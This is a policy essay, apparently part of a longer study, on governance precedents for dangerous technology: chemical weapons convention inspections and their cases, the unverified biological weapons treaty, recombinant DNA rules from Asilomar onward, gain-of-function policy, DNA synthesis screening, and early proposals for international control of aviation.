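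Inspectors very rarely visit an ordinary chemical plant. By the early 2010s governments had declared about 5,400 industrial facilities, and before the pandemic the agency carried out 241 industry inspections a year. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation to the OPCW calls for a return to that number. At that rate, visiting every declared facility once would take about 22 years. Coverage is somewhat better than this suggests, because many of those facilities fall below the inspection thresholds and inspectors return more often to the sensitive ones.

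### The inspection nobody has requested

Routine visits go only to declared plants, the same weakness that Iraq exploited under nuclear inspection. The CWC addresses this with challenge inspections, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can set out within 12 hours of notifying it. The agency's 41-state Executive Council can block a request only by a three-quarters vote. The main concession to the host is that it can keep inspectors outside the disputed area for up to four and a half days after they land.

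In almost thirty years, no member has asked for a challenge inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused both Russia and Iran of violating the convention. There are several likely reasons:

- Four days may be enough to clean a small laboratory, and a cheat who passes the inspection can claim to be innocent.
- The accuser may have to reveal how it knew where to look.
- The accused can retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's own military sites.
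- Governments have milder options, such as formal questions or a visit that a victim state requests on its own territory.

Challenge inspections have gone unused for so long that the first request would now look like a grave escalation, which gives states another reason not to make one. The threat of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, but nobody can measure how much.

### Why the chemical industry wanted the treaty

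The large chemical manufacturers lobbied for these inspections, although companies rarely welcome inspectors. In the 1980s Iraq had made poison gas with ingredients and equipment from Western suppliers, and the industry wanted to distance itself from that trade. It also expected to be controlled in some way regardless, and preferred one set of international rules to varying national export bans. American companies advised the negotiators and opened plants for trial inspections, which is partly why the final text protects trade secrets so carefully.

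Chemical companies also had sales to protect. The treaty bars members from supplying Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members and, since 2000, from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. Members may export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only after its government assures them in writing that the chemicals will be used for peaceful purposes. When American ratification was in doubt, the industry's trade association warned that staying out could cost its members as much as $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

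Free riders usually benefit from staying outside a treaty, but the trade limits put them at a disadvantage. Membership grew from 87 states in 1997 to 193. The limits cannot explain all of that growth, because many of the newcomers had hardly any chemical industry and joined for diplomatic reasons. The limits also failed to persuade Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which had military reasons to stay outside. Israel has signed but not ratified, and South Sudan is the fourth country outside. The limits probably worked best on governments that traded in chemicals and had no strong wish for chemical weapons.

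### The declared stockpiles

Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes. Russia held more than half and the United States most of the rest. NACWC, the Indian government's authority for the convention, puts 70,493 tonnes of the total in the most dangerous category. Members also declared 97 production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use. OPCW inspectors made 2,053 visits to check the destruction of the weapons.

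Workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023, according to NACWC's *Demilitarisation*. This was eleven years after the treaty's final deadline, which already included a five-year extension. Burning or neutralising nerve agent without harming people nearby was slow and expensive, and the United States spent around $40 billion on its share.

The inspectorate is cheap by comparison. The OPCW has a budget of €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification, and employs about 500 people (OPCW, 2025). Its members have kept the budget nearly flat for years. In 2021 the agency's head, Fernando Arias, complained of a decade of lost purchasing power, according to The Trench's *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)*. The 2026 budget provides for only 210 industry inspections, and 32 members were behind with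 their payments when it was adopted.

Inspectors were only part of the reason for this disarmament. In 1985 the US Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the country's ageing stockpile, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to make deep cuts. The inspectors let the two countries, and everyone else, see that both were destroying their weapons.

### Syria

In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people by the US government's count. Syria joined the CWC the next month under threat of American air strikes. Foreign ships took away about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during the civil war. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that everything Syria declared was destroyed, including 27 production facilities.

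But Syria had not declared everything. Its air force kept dropping chlorine on opposition towns, and in April 2017 it killed more than 80 people with sarin at Khan Shaykhun. From 2014, inspectors listed 26 unresolved issues with the declaration, some involving large quantities of chemical warfare agents, and 19 were still open in March 2026.

At first the OPCW had a mandate to determine whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. A joint team with the United Nations named culprits from 2015 until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018, OPCW members voted to let the agency itself identify attackers in Syria. Russia objected but could not block the decision alone, because no country has a veto in the OPCW.

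The agency's investigators have since published five reports on seven attacks, blaming the Syrian air force for six and the Islamic State group for one. In the latest report, published in January 2026, they found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a Syrian helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine in the town of Kafr Zeita on the evening of 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom they could name. The investigation took almost two years, and the report came out more than nine years after the attack.

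The treaty's members punished Syria slowly and lightly. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did nothing. In April 2021 members suspended its rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW, the first time they had done this to any member. The American missile strikes of 2017 and the American, British and French strikes of 2018 were harsher, but they were not made under the treaty.

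The hidden weapons came to light only after the Assad government fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites. The OPCW now thinks that more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, and the new authorities have given it some 50,000 pages of documents. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base in the Aleppo area to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard a month earlier. In May the agency reported finding dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the Associated Press (2026). In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed since 2014, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). By then the Executive Council had voted to restore Syria's rights, on a proposal co-sponsored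 by 66 countries, as announced in the Qatar Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026).

Libya had also hidden part of its arsenal. It joined the treaty in 2004 and declared its mustard gas, but in 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's fall, the new government found and declared chemical shells that he had kept back. In both countries, inspectors removed most of the arsenal but could reach the rest only after a change of government. Removing 1,300 tonnes of Syria's arsenal during the civil war very probably saved lives, but Syria kept enough to continue gassing towns.

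### Poisonings linked to Russia

In September 2017, OPCW inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons. Six months later, in the English city of Salisbury, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent first developed in the Soviet Union. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that summer after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that had held the poison. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a similar poisoning in 2020. In both cases the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the substance used. Russia denies involvement in either poisoning or in Navalny's death in prison in 2024.

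The treaty's members have used the diplomatic means available to them. They added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. In 2021 Britain and 44 other countries put formal questions to Russia about Navalny but got no answer that satisfied them. In 2023 the members did not re-elect Russia to the Executive Council. Individual governments have imposed the penalties with direct effects. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

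Samples from the battlefield in Ukraine have contained CS, a tear gas that police may use but armies may not. The OPCW's investigators cannot say who used it, because their power to name attackers covers only Syria. Members would have to vote to extend that power to another country, and so far they haven't.

### A treaty without inspectors

The BWC also has a general-purpose criterion, which bars members from developing or keeping germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no procedure for detecting violations. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers thought germs made unreliable weapons, so the United States felt it was giving up little. The Soviet Union would not have accepted foreign inspectors anyway. The British and American governments settled for a ban without verification, which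 seemed better than no ban.

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Russia tried this in 2022, alleging that the United States was doing weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Since 1987 members have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Many don't send one, and nobody checks the reports that arrive.

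### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that the treaty named to hold its official documents, but it broke the treaty on an enormous scale. Around 1973 it set up Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat and military laboratories together came to employ tens of thousands of people to work on weapons such as anthrax and smallpox.

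In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the meat story plausible. The full extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged only when senior scientists defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

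In January 1991, American and British experts toured four Biopreparat institutes and found chambers for testing explosives and aerosols, which made little sense in a drug company. Their hosts denied any weapons work and kept some rooms closed. A 1992 agreement provided for more visits, but these arrangements broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories. The 1991 visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme, which suggests that inspection could have exposed it sooner, although they already knew what to look for from Pasechnik's information.

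### The protocol of 2001

After these revelations, BWC members tried to add a way to verify compliance. Government scientists reported in 1993 that no single measure could do this but that several in combination would help. Negotiations began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a draft protocol of about 200 pages. Under it, countries would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, accepted a limited number of random visits, and submitted to an investigation if others accused them of violations. A new agency modelled on the OPCW would have run the system.

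In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no amount of redrafting would rescue it. It had three main arguments, and each had some force:

- **Dual-use laboratories.** Vaccine plants, breweries and university departments own equipment that could also serve a weapons programme. The draft would have covered only a fraction of them, and a visitor to a guilty one might see nothing unusual. Supporters replied that a false declaration gives investigators something to test, and that a cheat who must keep up a cover story runs more risks.
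- **Commercial and military secrets.** Wasil and colleagues cite the American concern about proprietary information. Drug companies feared that visitors could carry off a valuable strain of microbe in a swab, a greater worry than most chemical manufacturers had. The Pentagon did not want foreigners learning about weak points in American biodefence. Supporters pointed out that chemical companies had lived with managed access since 1997.
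- **False assurance.** A clean report on a guilty country could be worse than no report, because other countries would relax. Nuclear inspectors had given Iraq clean reports before 1991. But they came back with wider powers, and under the BWC there was nobody to send back.

Other governments could have gone ahead without the United States, but they didn't want a regime that left out the world's largest biotechnology industry. Some also had doubts about the protocol and were content to let Washington take the blame. That autumn someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory. The draft protocol would have required the United States to declare that laboratory, but a visit would probably not have revealed what one employee was planning.

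### Four officials and a long negotiation

In 2006 members gave the BWC a support unit in Geneva with a staff of three, which now has four. The staff organise meetings, circulate the yearly reports and help countries write national laws, but they have no power to investigate.

In 2022 members agreed to discuss verification again and set up a working group on seven subjects. Its mandate allows for "possible legally-binding measures", according to the United Nations' *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026). The group decides by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. CBW Events' daily account of the August 2026 talks, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), reports that delegates had by then accepted 93.5% of the draft report, at least informally, but that on the first day several refused to confirm in public what they had agreed to in private. Iran and Russia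 had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification.

By the end of that week, negotiators had settled almost all the wording on what verification talks might cover, but this wording only sets topics for another working group to discuss. Even complete success would leave the treaty without inspectors for years. The two new bodies closest to agreement would advise on science and help poorer members with peaceful biology. The hardest dispute was over trade. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes one camp that wants easier access to biological materials and equipment and another that insists on its right to refuse exports.

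Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told the group that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

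### Inspection or the technology?

The CWC has a better record partly because it has inspectors and partly because chemical weapons are easier to inspect than biological ones. An army that wants to fight with gas needs hundreds or thousands of tonnes of it, along with factories, filled shells and depots. Inspectors can count these, and a country that has destroyed its stockpile needs time and a large plant to replace it. A government could destroy every gram of a biological agent and then grow a new supply from a frozen vial, so inspectors would learn little from counting its stock.

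The poisonings support this explanation. The OPCW could account for some 40,000 tonnes of Russian chemical weapons, but it had no way to detect a few grams of Novichok. When the amounts are tiny, chemical inspection fails in much the same way that critics of the 2001 protocol said biological inspection would.

Iraq, however, is the best evidence that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme, at least if it is large. For four years after the Gulf War, Iraq told UN inspectors that it had never made biological weapons. The inspectors added up the country's imports of nutrients for growing bacteria and found that it had bought many tonnes more than its hospitals could have used. Iraq confessed to a weapons programme in July 1995, and admitted much more in August after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. But these inspectors could go anywhere in a defeated country under sanctions,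 and no government would voluntarily accept inspections on those terms.

The Soviet biological weapons programme was far larger than Iraq's. Regular inspection would probably have forced the Soviet Union to shrink it, hide it better or refuse entry, and a refusal would have given other governments grounds for suspicion. The lack of inspectors therefore did real damage in this case. But inspection was politically impossible when the biological treaty was negotiated, because Moscow did not accept intrusive inspection of its weapons until some fifteen years later, in the late 1980s, when the chemical treaty was still under negotiation.

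Even so, biological weapons have stayed rare. CBW Events gives the BWC a major part of the credit. Surely another reason is that the weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. Those drawbacks matter much less to a small group that only wants to kill than they do to generals. Inspecting states would do little to stop such a group, but rules for risky experiments and screening of DNA orders might.

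## Genetic engineering: from a scientists' pause to graded rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. They usually put the product, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows easily in the laboratory and has close relatives in the human gut. Some of them began to worry that a spliced bacterium could escape and spread antibiotic resistance or genes from a tumour virus. Nobody had fallen ill, and there were no data on how likely that was. Scientists whose own work would be affected were the first to ask for controls.

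### The pause of 1974

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

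Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The pause was easy to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, the signatories were giving up work of their own, and attendees at the coming meeting would decide within months whether to continue it.

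### Asilomar

The invitation-only meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. On the last day the participants debated a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands.

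Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The final version of their statement, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), set out four levels of precaution. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required air locks and a shower on leaving. The rules were to start strict and loosen as knowledge improved. A few experiments had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

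The idea of breeding bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory made agreement easier, because people could support it even if they disagreed about the size of the danger. According to the statement, such bacteria should make experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude".

### Matching the experiment to the laboratory

The NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes two scales that were used together. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one. Biological containment started at EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 was a strain so weakened that no more than one in 100 million of the spliced genes should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain that had also passed tests in animals.

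Every experiment needed a level on both scales. The table gives the levels for experiments that put a mixture of DNA fragments into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys and other primates | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological level | EK2, or EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 | EK2 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
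| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

The rules were strictest for primate DNA because it was the most likely to contain a virus that infects people. A researcher who purified a single harmless fragment to 99% could drop one level on either the P or the EK scale, so bird DNA then needed P2 with EK2, or P3 with EK1. As of January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 strain for approval, so primate work could be done only in the few P4 laboratories.

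The scientist first estimated the hazard in the grant application. A biohazard committee at the university certified the laboratory and its equipment. The NIH's scientific reviewers then checked the scientist's estimate when they assessed the proposal, and could send disputes to the national Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC. No new inspection agency was needed, because the scientists already had to apply to the NIH for money.

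The NIH enforced its rules by threatening to withdraw that money. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the RAC, argues in the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, a former NIH director, that this worked because the federal government paid for most of the research. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. The NIH penalised his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

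Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the NIH both promoted and policed a technology. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Fredrickson preferred guidelines to a law partly because guidelines are easier to revise, but his 1976 version contained no clear procedure for revising it.

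### Loosening the rules

Later evidence was reassuring. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. NIH scientists working in a P4 laboratory then put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. The virus alone infected mice easily, but the altered bacteria were far less infectious or did not infect them at all.

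*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) traces how the rules changed in response. A revision in December 1978 added a procedure for further changes, with public notice and open meetings, and the RAC gained 14 members, six of whom were not biologists. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments with the standard strain, which scientists used in about 80% of studies. In July 1981 it exempted most of that work.

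By then some of the people who had asked for the rules wanted to get rid of them. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed with Allan Campbell in 1981 to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. They are still mandatory for those institutions, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

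The feared danger never appeared, but Walters thinks the early rules set the field back by two or three years at most. That seems a reasonable delay to accept for protection against a risk that nobody could estimate in 1975. Fredrickson was more critical of one effect. He wrote that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because the experiments that could settle the question were among the hardest to get permission for. Complying with the rules also took effort. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British government research site.

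The committee relaxed the rules when scientists wanted them relaxed and the evidence supported doing so. Nobody knows whether it would have tightened them as readily if the evidence had shown greater risks and the same scientists had objected.

### Companies outside the guidelines

The guidelines bound only people who took federal money, so a company that paid for its own research could ignore them. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the work, and none passed. A 1980 bill that would only have required companies to report what they were doing also failed.

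Most companies complied anyway. Genentech and Eli Lilly, which wanted to make human insulin in bacteria, voluntarily sent the RAC their plans for large-scale production. The companies depended on university scientists and had reason to fear a stricter law if they refused. But the committee, which had made a point of meeting in public, then had to decide whether to meet in private to protect trade secrets.

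Some towns went further. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked a board of residents to look into the research. The board heard 75 hours of testimony and found unanimously that the work could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the federal guidelines to all such work in the city, whoever paid for it. It banned the most hazardous experiments, required institutions to try to monitor their staff's gut bacteria, and set up a city committee to visit laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day and possible closure.

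The biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge regardless. Its lawyer told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that there was "a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge". *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), by the historian Robin Scheffler, explains that venture capitalists would pay for exciting ideas, but a bank financing a factory wanted to know that the town would still allow the factory in ten years. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) adds that when Cambridge accidentally left the rules out of its published bylaws, Biogen asked the city to put them back.

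The Boston area became the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, so clear local rules did not prevent one from forming. This doesn't show that regulation attracts companies, because the universities were also a powerful attraction and some Californian firms looked for places with fewer rules. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* reports that the Genetics Institute withdrew its application for a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville as a similar ordinance approached.

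Other governments coordinated mostly by copying the American rules. Canada and several western European countries agreed to follow the NIH guidelines. Britain wrote its own, which Singer judged broadly similar, although they prohibited no experiment outright. From 1978, British law also required laboratories, including those run by companies, to notify the authorities before starting this kind of work. Governments coordinated without a treaty, and they had little to gain from abandoning the shared approach because the rules were getting looser everywhere.

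### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of Asilomar asked how to keep laboratory organisms from escaping. They mostly set aside whether anyone would splice genes to make weapons, whether doctors should alter human embryos, and who would own the results. Critics have long objected that a small group of scientists chose both the questions and the people who would answer them.

The programme did include a session on ethical and legal concerns, but a lawyer there mainly warned that a laboratory could face ruinous lawsuits, which is a reason for caution rather than a discussion of ethics. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) recounts the memories of one of the four nonscientists who took part. He brought many of the organisers back together twenty-five years later, and their consensus was that the meeting had succeeded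 only because they had deliberately narrowed the agenda.

That reply is convincing about 1975, since a meeting of a few days could settle how to design laboratories but not whether it was moral to alter human beings. The reply is weaker for the years afterwards, because no other body took up the missing questions with the same energy. In June 1982 the RAC decided not to forbid the use of recombinant DNA for weapons, reasoning that the Biological Weapons Convention already did so. A clause in an American funding guideline wouldn't have stopped the secret Soviet programme, which was by then using genetic engineering, but the committee was relying on a treaty that had no inspectors.

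In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference there. Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute organised the meeting, according to *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*. This time the programme included biological weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms designed for release into the environment, and the guests included ethicists, lawyers and security experts. The 1974 letter had asked only for a delay, but some participants in 2025 urged scientists never to build "mirror life", bacteria made from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise.

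As defenders of the first meeting would have predicted, the broader agenda led participants to produce separate appeals rather than a single set of rules that a funding agency could adopt.

### The gene-edited babies of 2018

Altering human embryos was one of the subjects scientists at Asilomar had avoided. By 2015, a cheap gene-editing tool called CRISPR had made it practical. That December, an international summit declared it would be irresponsible to create a pregnancy from an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. Chinese government rules had forbidden fertility clinics to do this since 2003.

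In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The medical case was poor, because clinics already had a safe way to keep an HIV-positive father from infecting his child. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, so nobody could be sure they would work.

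The norms failed for fairly ordinary reasons. China's rules carried no serious penalty for a researcher. Investigators later found that He had forged the approval of an ethics committee, the check the system relied on. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but they weren't expected to report to any body. A grant-giver's threat also does little to deter someone who raises money elsewhere and works in secret.

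Afterwards, in December 2019, a Chinese court jailed He for three years for practising medicine illegally, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself. In March 2019, Berg and 17 other scientists and ethicists called for a temporary worldwide halt to pregnancies from edited embryos. Other leading scientists thought a formal moratorium unwise, and governments have not jointly adopted one.

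The norms may still have had some effect. Scientists condemned He almost unanimously, and his experiment did not bring him a career that would tempt others to copy it. But commercial interest has returned. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, though it promised not to rush into using it. This money is private, and the NIH guidelines of 1976 also left privately funded research uncovered.

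### Risky pathogen research

The 1976 guidelines addressed accidents with organisms that might be dangerous. A harder problem arose in 2011, when teams in the Netherlands and the United States deliberately altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics replied that the knowledge was of limited use for surveillance and that a leak or misuse of the virus could start a pandemic. People call such work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

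American policy has since changed several times:

- **October 2014.** The White House paused federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, while an advisory board studied the risks and benefits.
- **December 2017.** The government lifted the pause. A panel in the Department of Health and Human Services would now review the riskiest proposals before the NIH paid for them. Over the next several years it received only a handful, because the definition was narrow and the NIH decided what to send.
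- **May 2024.** The White House published a broader policy, which covered more pathogens and gave universities the first responsibility for spotting risky projects. It was due to take effect a year later.
- **5 May 2025.** One day before that date, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. That summer the NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies.

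The 120 days ended in September 2025. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the government had replaced the policy, according to Legis1 (2026). The 2014 pause lasted three years but included a review that could end it, while scientists whose projects stopped in 2025 had no comparable way to resume them for at least a year.

All these policies use the same lever as in 1976, and it has grown shorter. Walters reports that federal spending on health research roughly doubled between 1986 and 1995, from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's tripled from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion. The 2025 order did recognise the problem. It asked for a strategy, including proposals for legislation, to cover research without federal money. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) welcomed the request and urged the White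 House to approach Congress sooner. (ARI is the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and OSTP is the White House science office.)

### Screening DNA orders

Controls can also apply to the supply of DNA. Most laboratories now order at least some of their DNA from companies that build it to a requested sequence. This gives the companies a chance to stop dangerous orders from customers whom no funder or university supervises.

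Checking an order takes four steps:

1. Software compares the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. Specialists call a worrying match a "sequence of concern".
2. A biologist looks at the match, since many dangerous organisms share harmless genes with ordinary ones.
3. If the concern remains, staff verify that the customer is a real researcher with a legitimate reason for the order.
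4. The company fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and can alert the authorities.

American screening guidance extends beyond the DNA manufacturer. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the government's health preparedness office (ASPR), asks resellers and customers who pass the DNA on to verify the next recipient. It also asks makers of benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, to build in checks and vet their buyers.

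The companies began screening largely on their own. In 2009 a few of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers under a common protocol. The consortium estimates that its members have around 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but a malicious customer needs only one supplier outside the consortium. The consortium also can't do much to a member that screens carelessly, a weakness it shares with the voluntary pledges of AI companies.

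Screening also puts careful firms at a disadvantage. The software is cheap to run, but each false alarm takes up an expert's time and delays an honest customer. DNA has become much cheaper and expert labour hasn't, so review accounts for a growing share of the price. A company that skips it can sell faster and for less, while still benefiting from the public trust that its competitors' spending on screening maintains. Established companies therefore have a reason to want a legal requirement to screen, much as the chemical manufacturers did.

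Screening has other weaknesses. Companies use different lists and software of varying quality, and the lists cover only what scientists already know to be dangerous. Benchtop machines could let users do their own synthesis, where no supplier's staff can check it. Better tests of screening would help, since a customer or a government can't easily tell a thorough company from one that merely says it screens.

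The US government moved towards making nucleic acid synthesis screening mandatory, then stalled. It issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the next step, which would require recipients of federal research money to buy from companies that screen. Parts of the framework took effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, the executive order on pathogen research told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. They had not done so by July 2026.

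*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the order as countermanding the funding requirement and leaving the future of screening uncertain. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, instead credits the administration with speeding up the move to binding rules, because the order called for enforcement. AEI is right about the text of the order, but a year after the deadline the replacement is still missing, which matters more to a company deciding whether to spend money on screening.

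Other governments had not closed the gap either. Britain published voluntary guidance for companies in October 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers to screen, but it would not bind them unless the European Parliament and the member states adopted it. In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), researchers, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening and record-keeping. A law in one country would still let customers there order from abroad unless it also covered imports.

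## Civil aviation: national regulators under shared standards

A country that regulates only its own airlines still has foreign ones flying over its cities. Governments dealt with this in 1944 by agreeing on common standards and leaving each state to apply them. Earlier plans to regulate aviation internationally had gone much further and dealt mainly with the threat of bombing.

### From a League air force to the Chicago Convention

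Many Europeans in the early 1930s expected the next war to open with air raids that would wreck their cities. Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". According to *World police for world peace* (2009), he also spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

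A country without bombers could load bombs into its passenger planes. The historian Waqar Zaidi shows in *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) that campaigners used this possibility to argue for controlling airliners as well as bombers. Their concern had some basis, since Germany adapted its Ju 52 airliner as a bomber and used it in the Spanish Civil War.

Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism* (2021) describes the remedy that campaigners proposed around the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932. States would keep only light aircraft and hand their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, which would run its own air force and airline. Many such plans also served their proposers' interests. *Silicon Sovereigns* notes that some "international" forces amounted to the proposer's own air force under another name.

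The idea survived until November 1944, when 54 nations met in Chicago, according to ICAO's *Proceedings of the International Civil Aviation Conference*. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body own and operate the airliners on the main intercontinental routes. DFAT's *Commonwealth Government to Fraser* (1944), a cable from Australia's diplomatic archives, shows that the Australian government already expected the proposal to fail because the United States and the Soviet Union opposed it. The Australian minister at the conference reported the outcome in *Drakeford to Forde* (1944). Brazil moved an amendment that praised international ownership as an objective but called it premature, and the amendment passed. France then asked for a trial on a single route, but the chairman ruled the request out of order.

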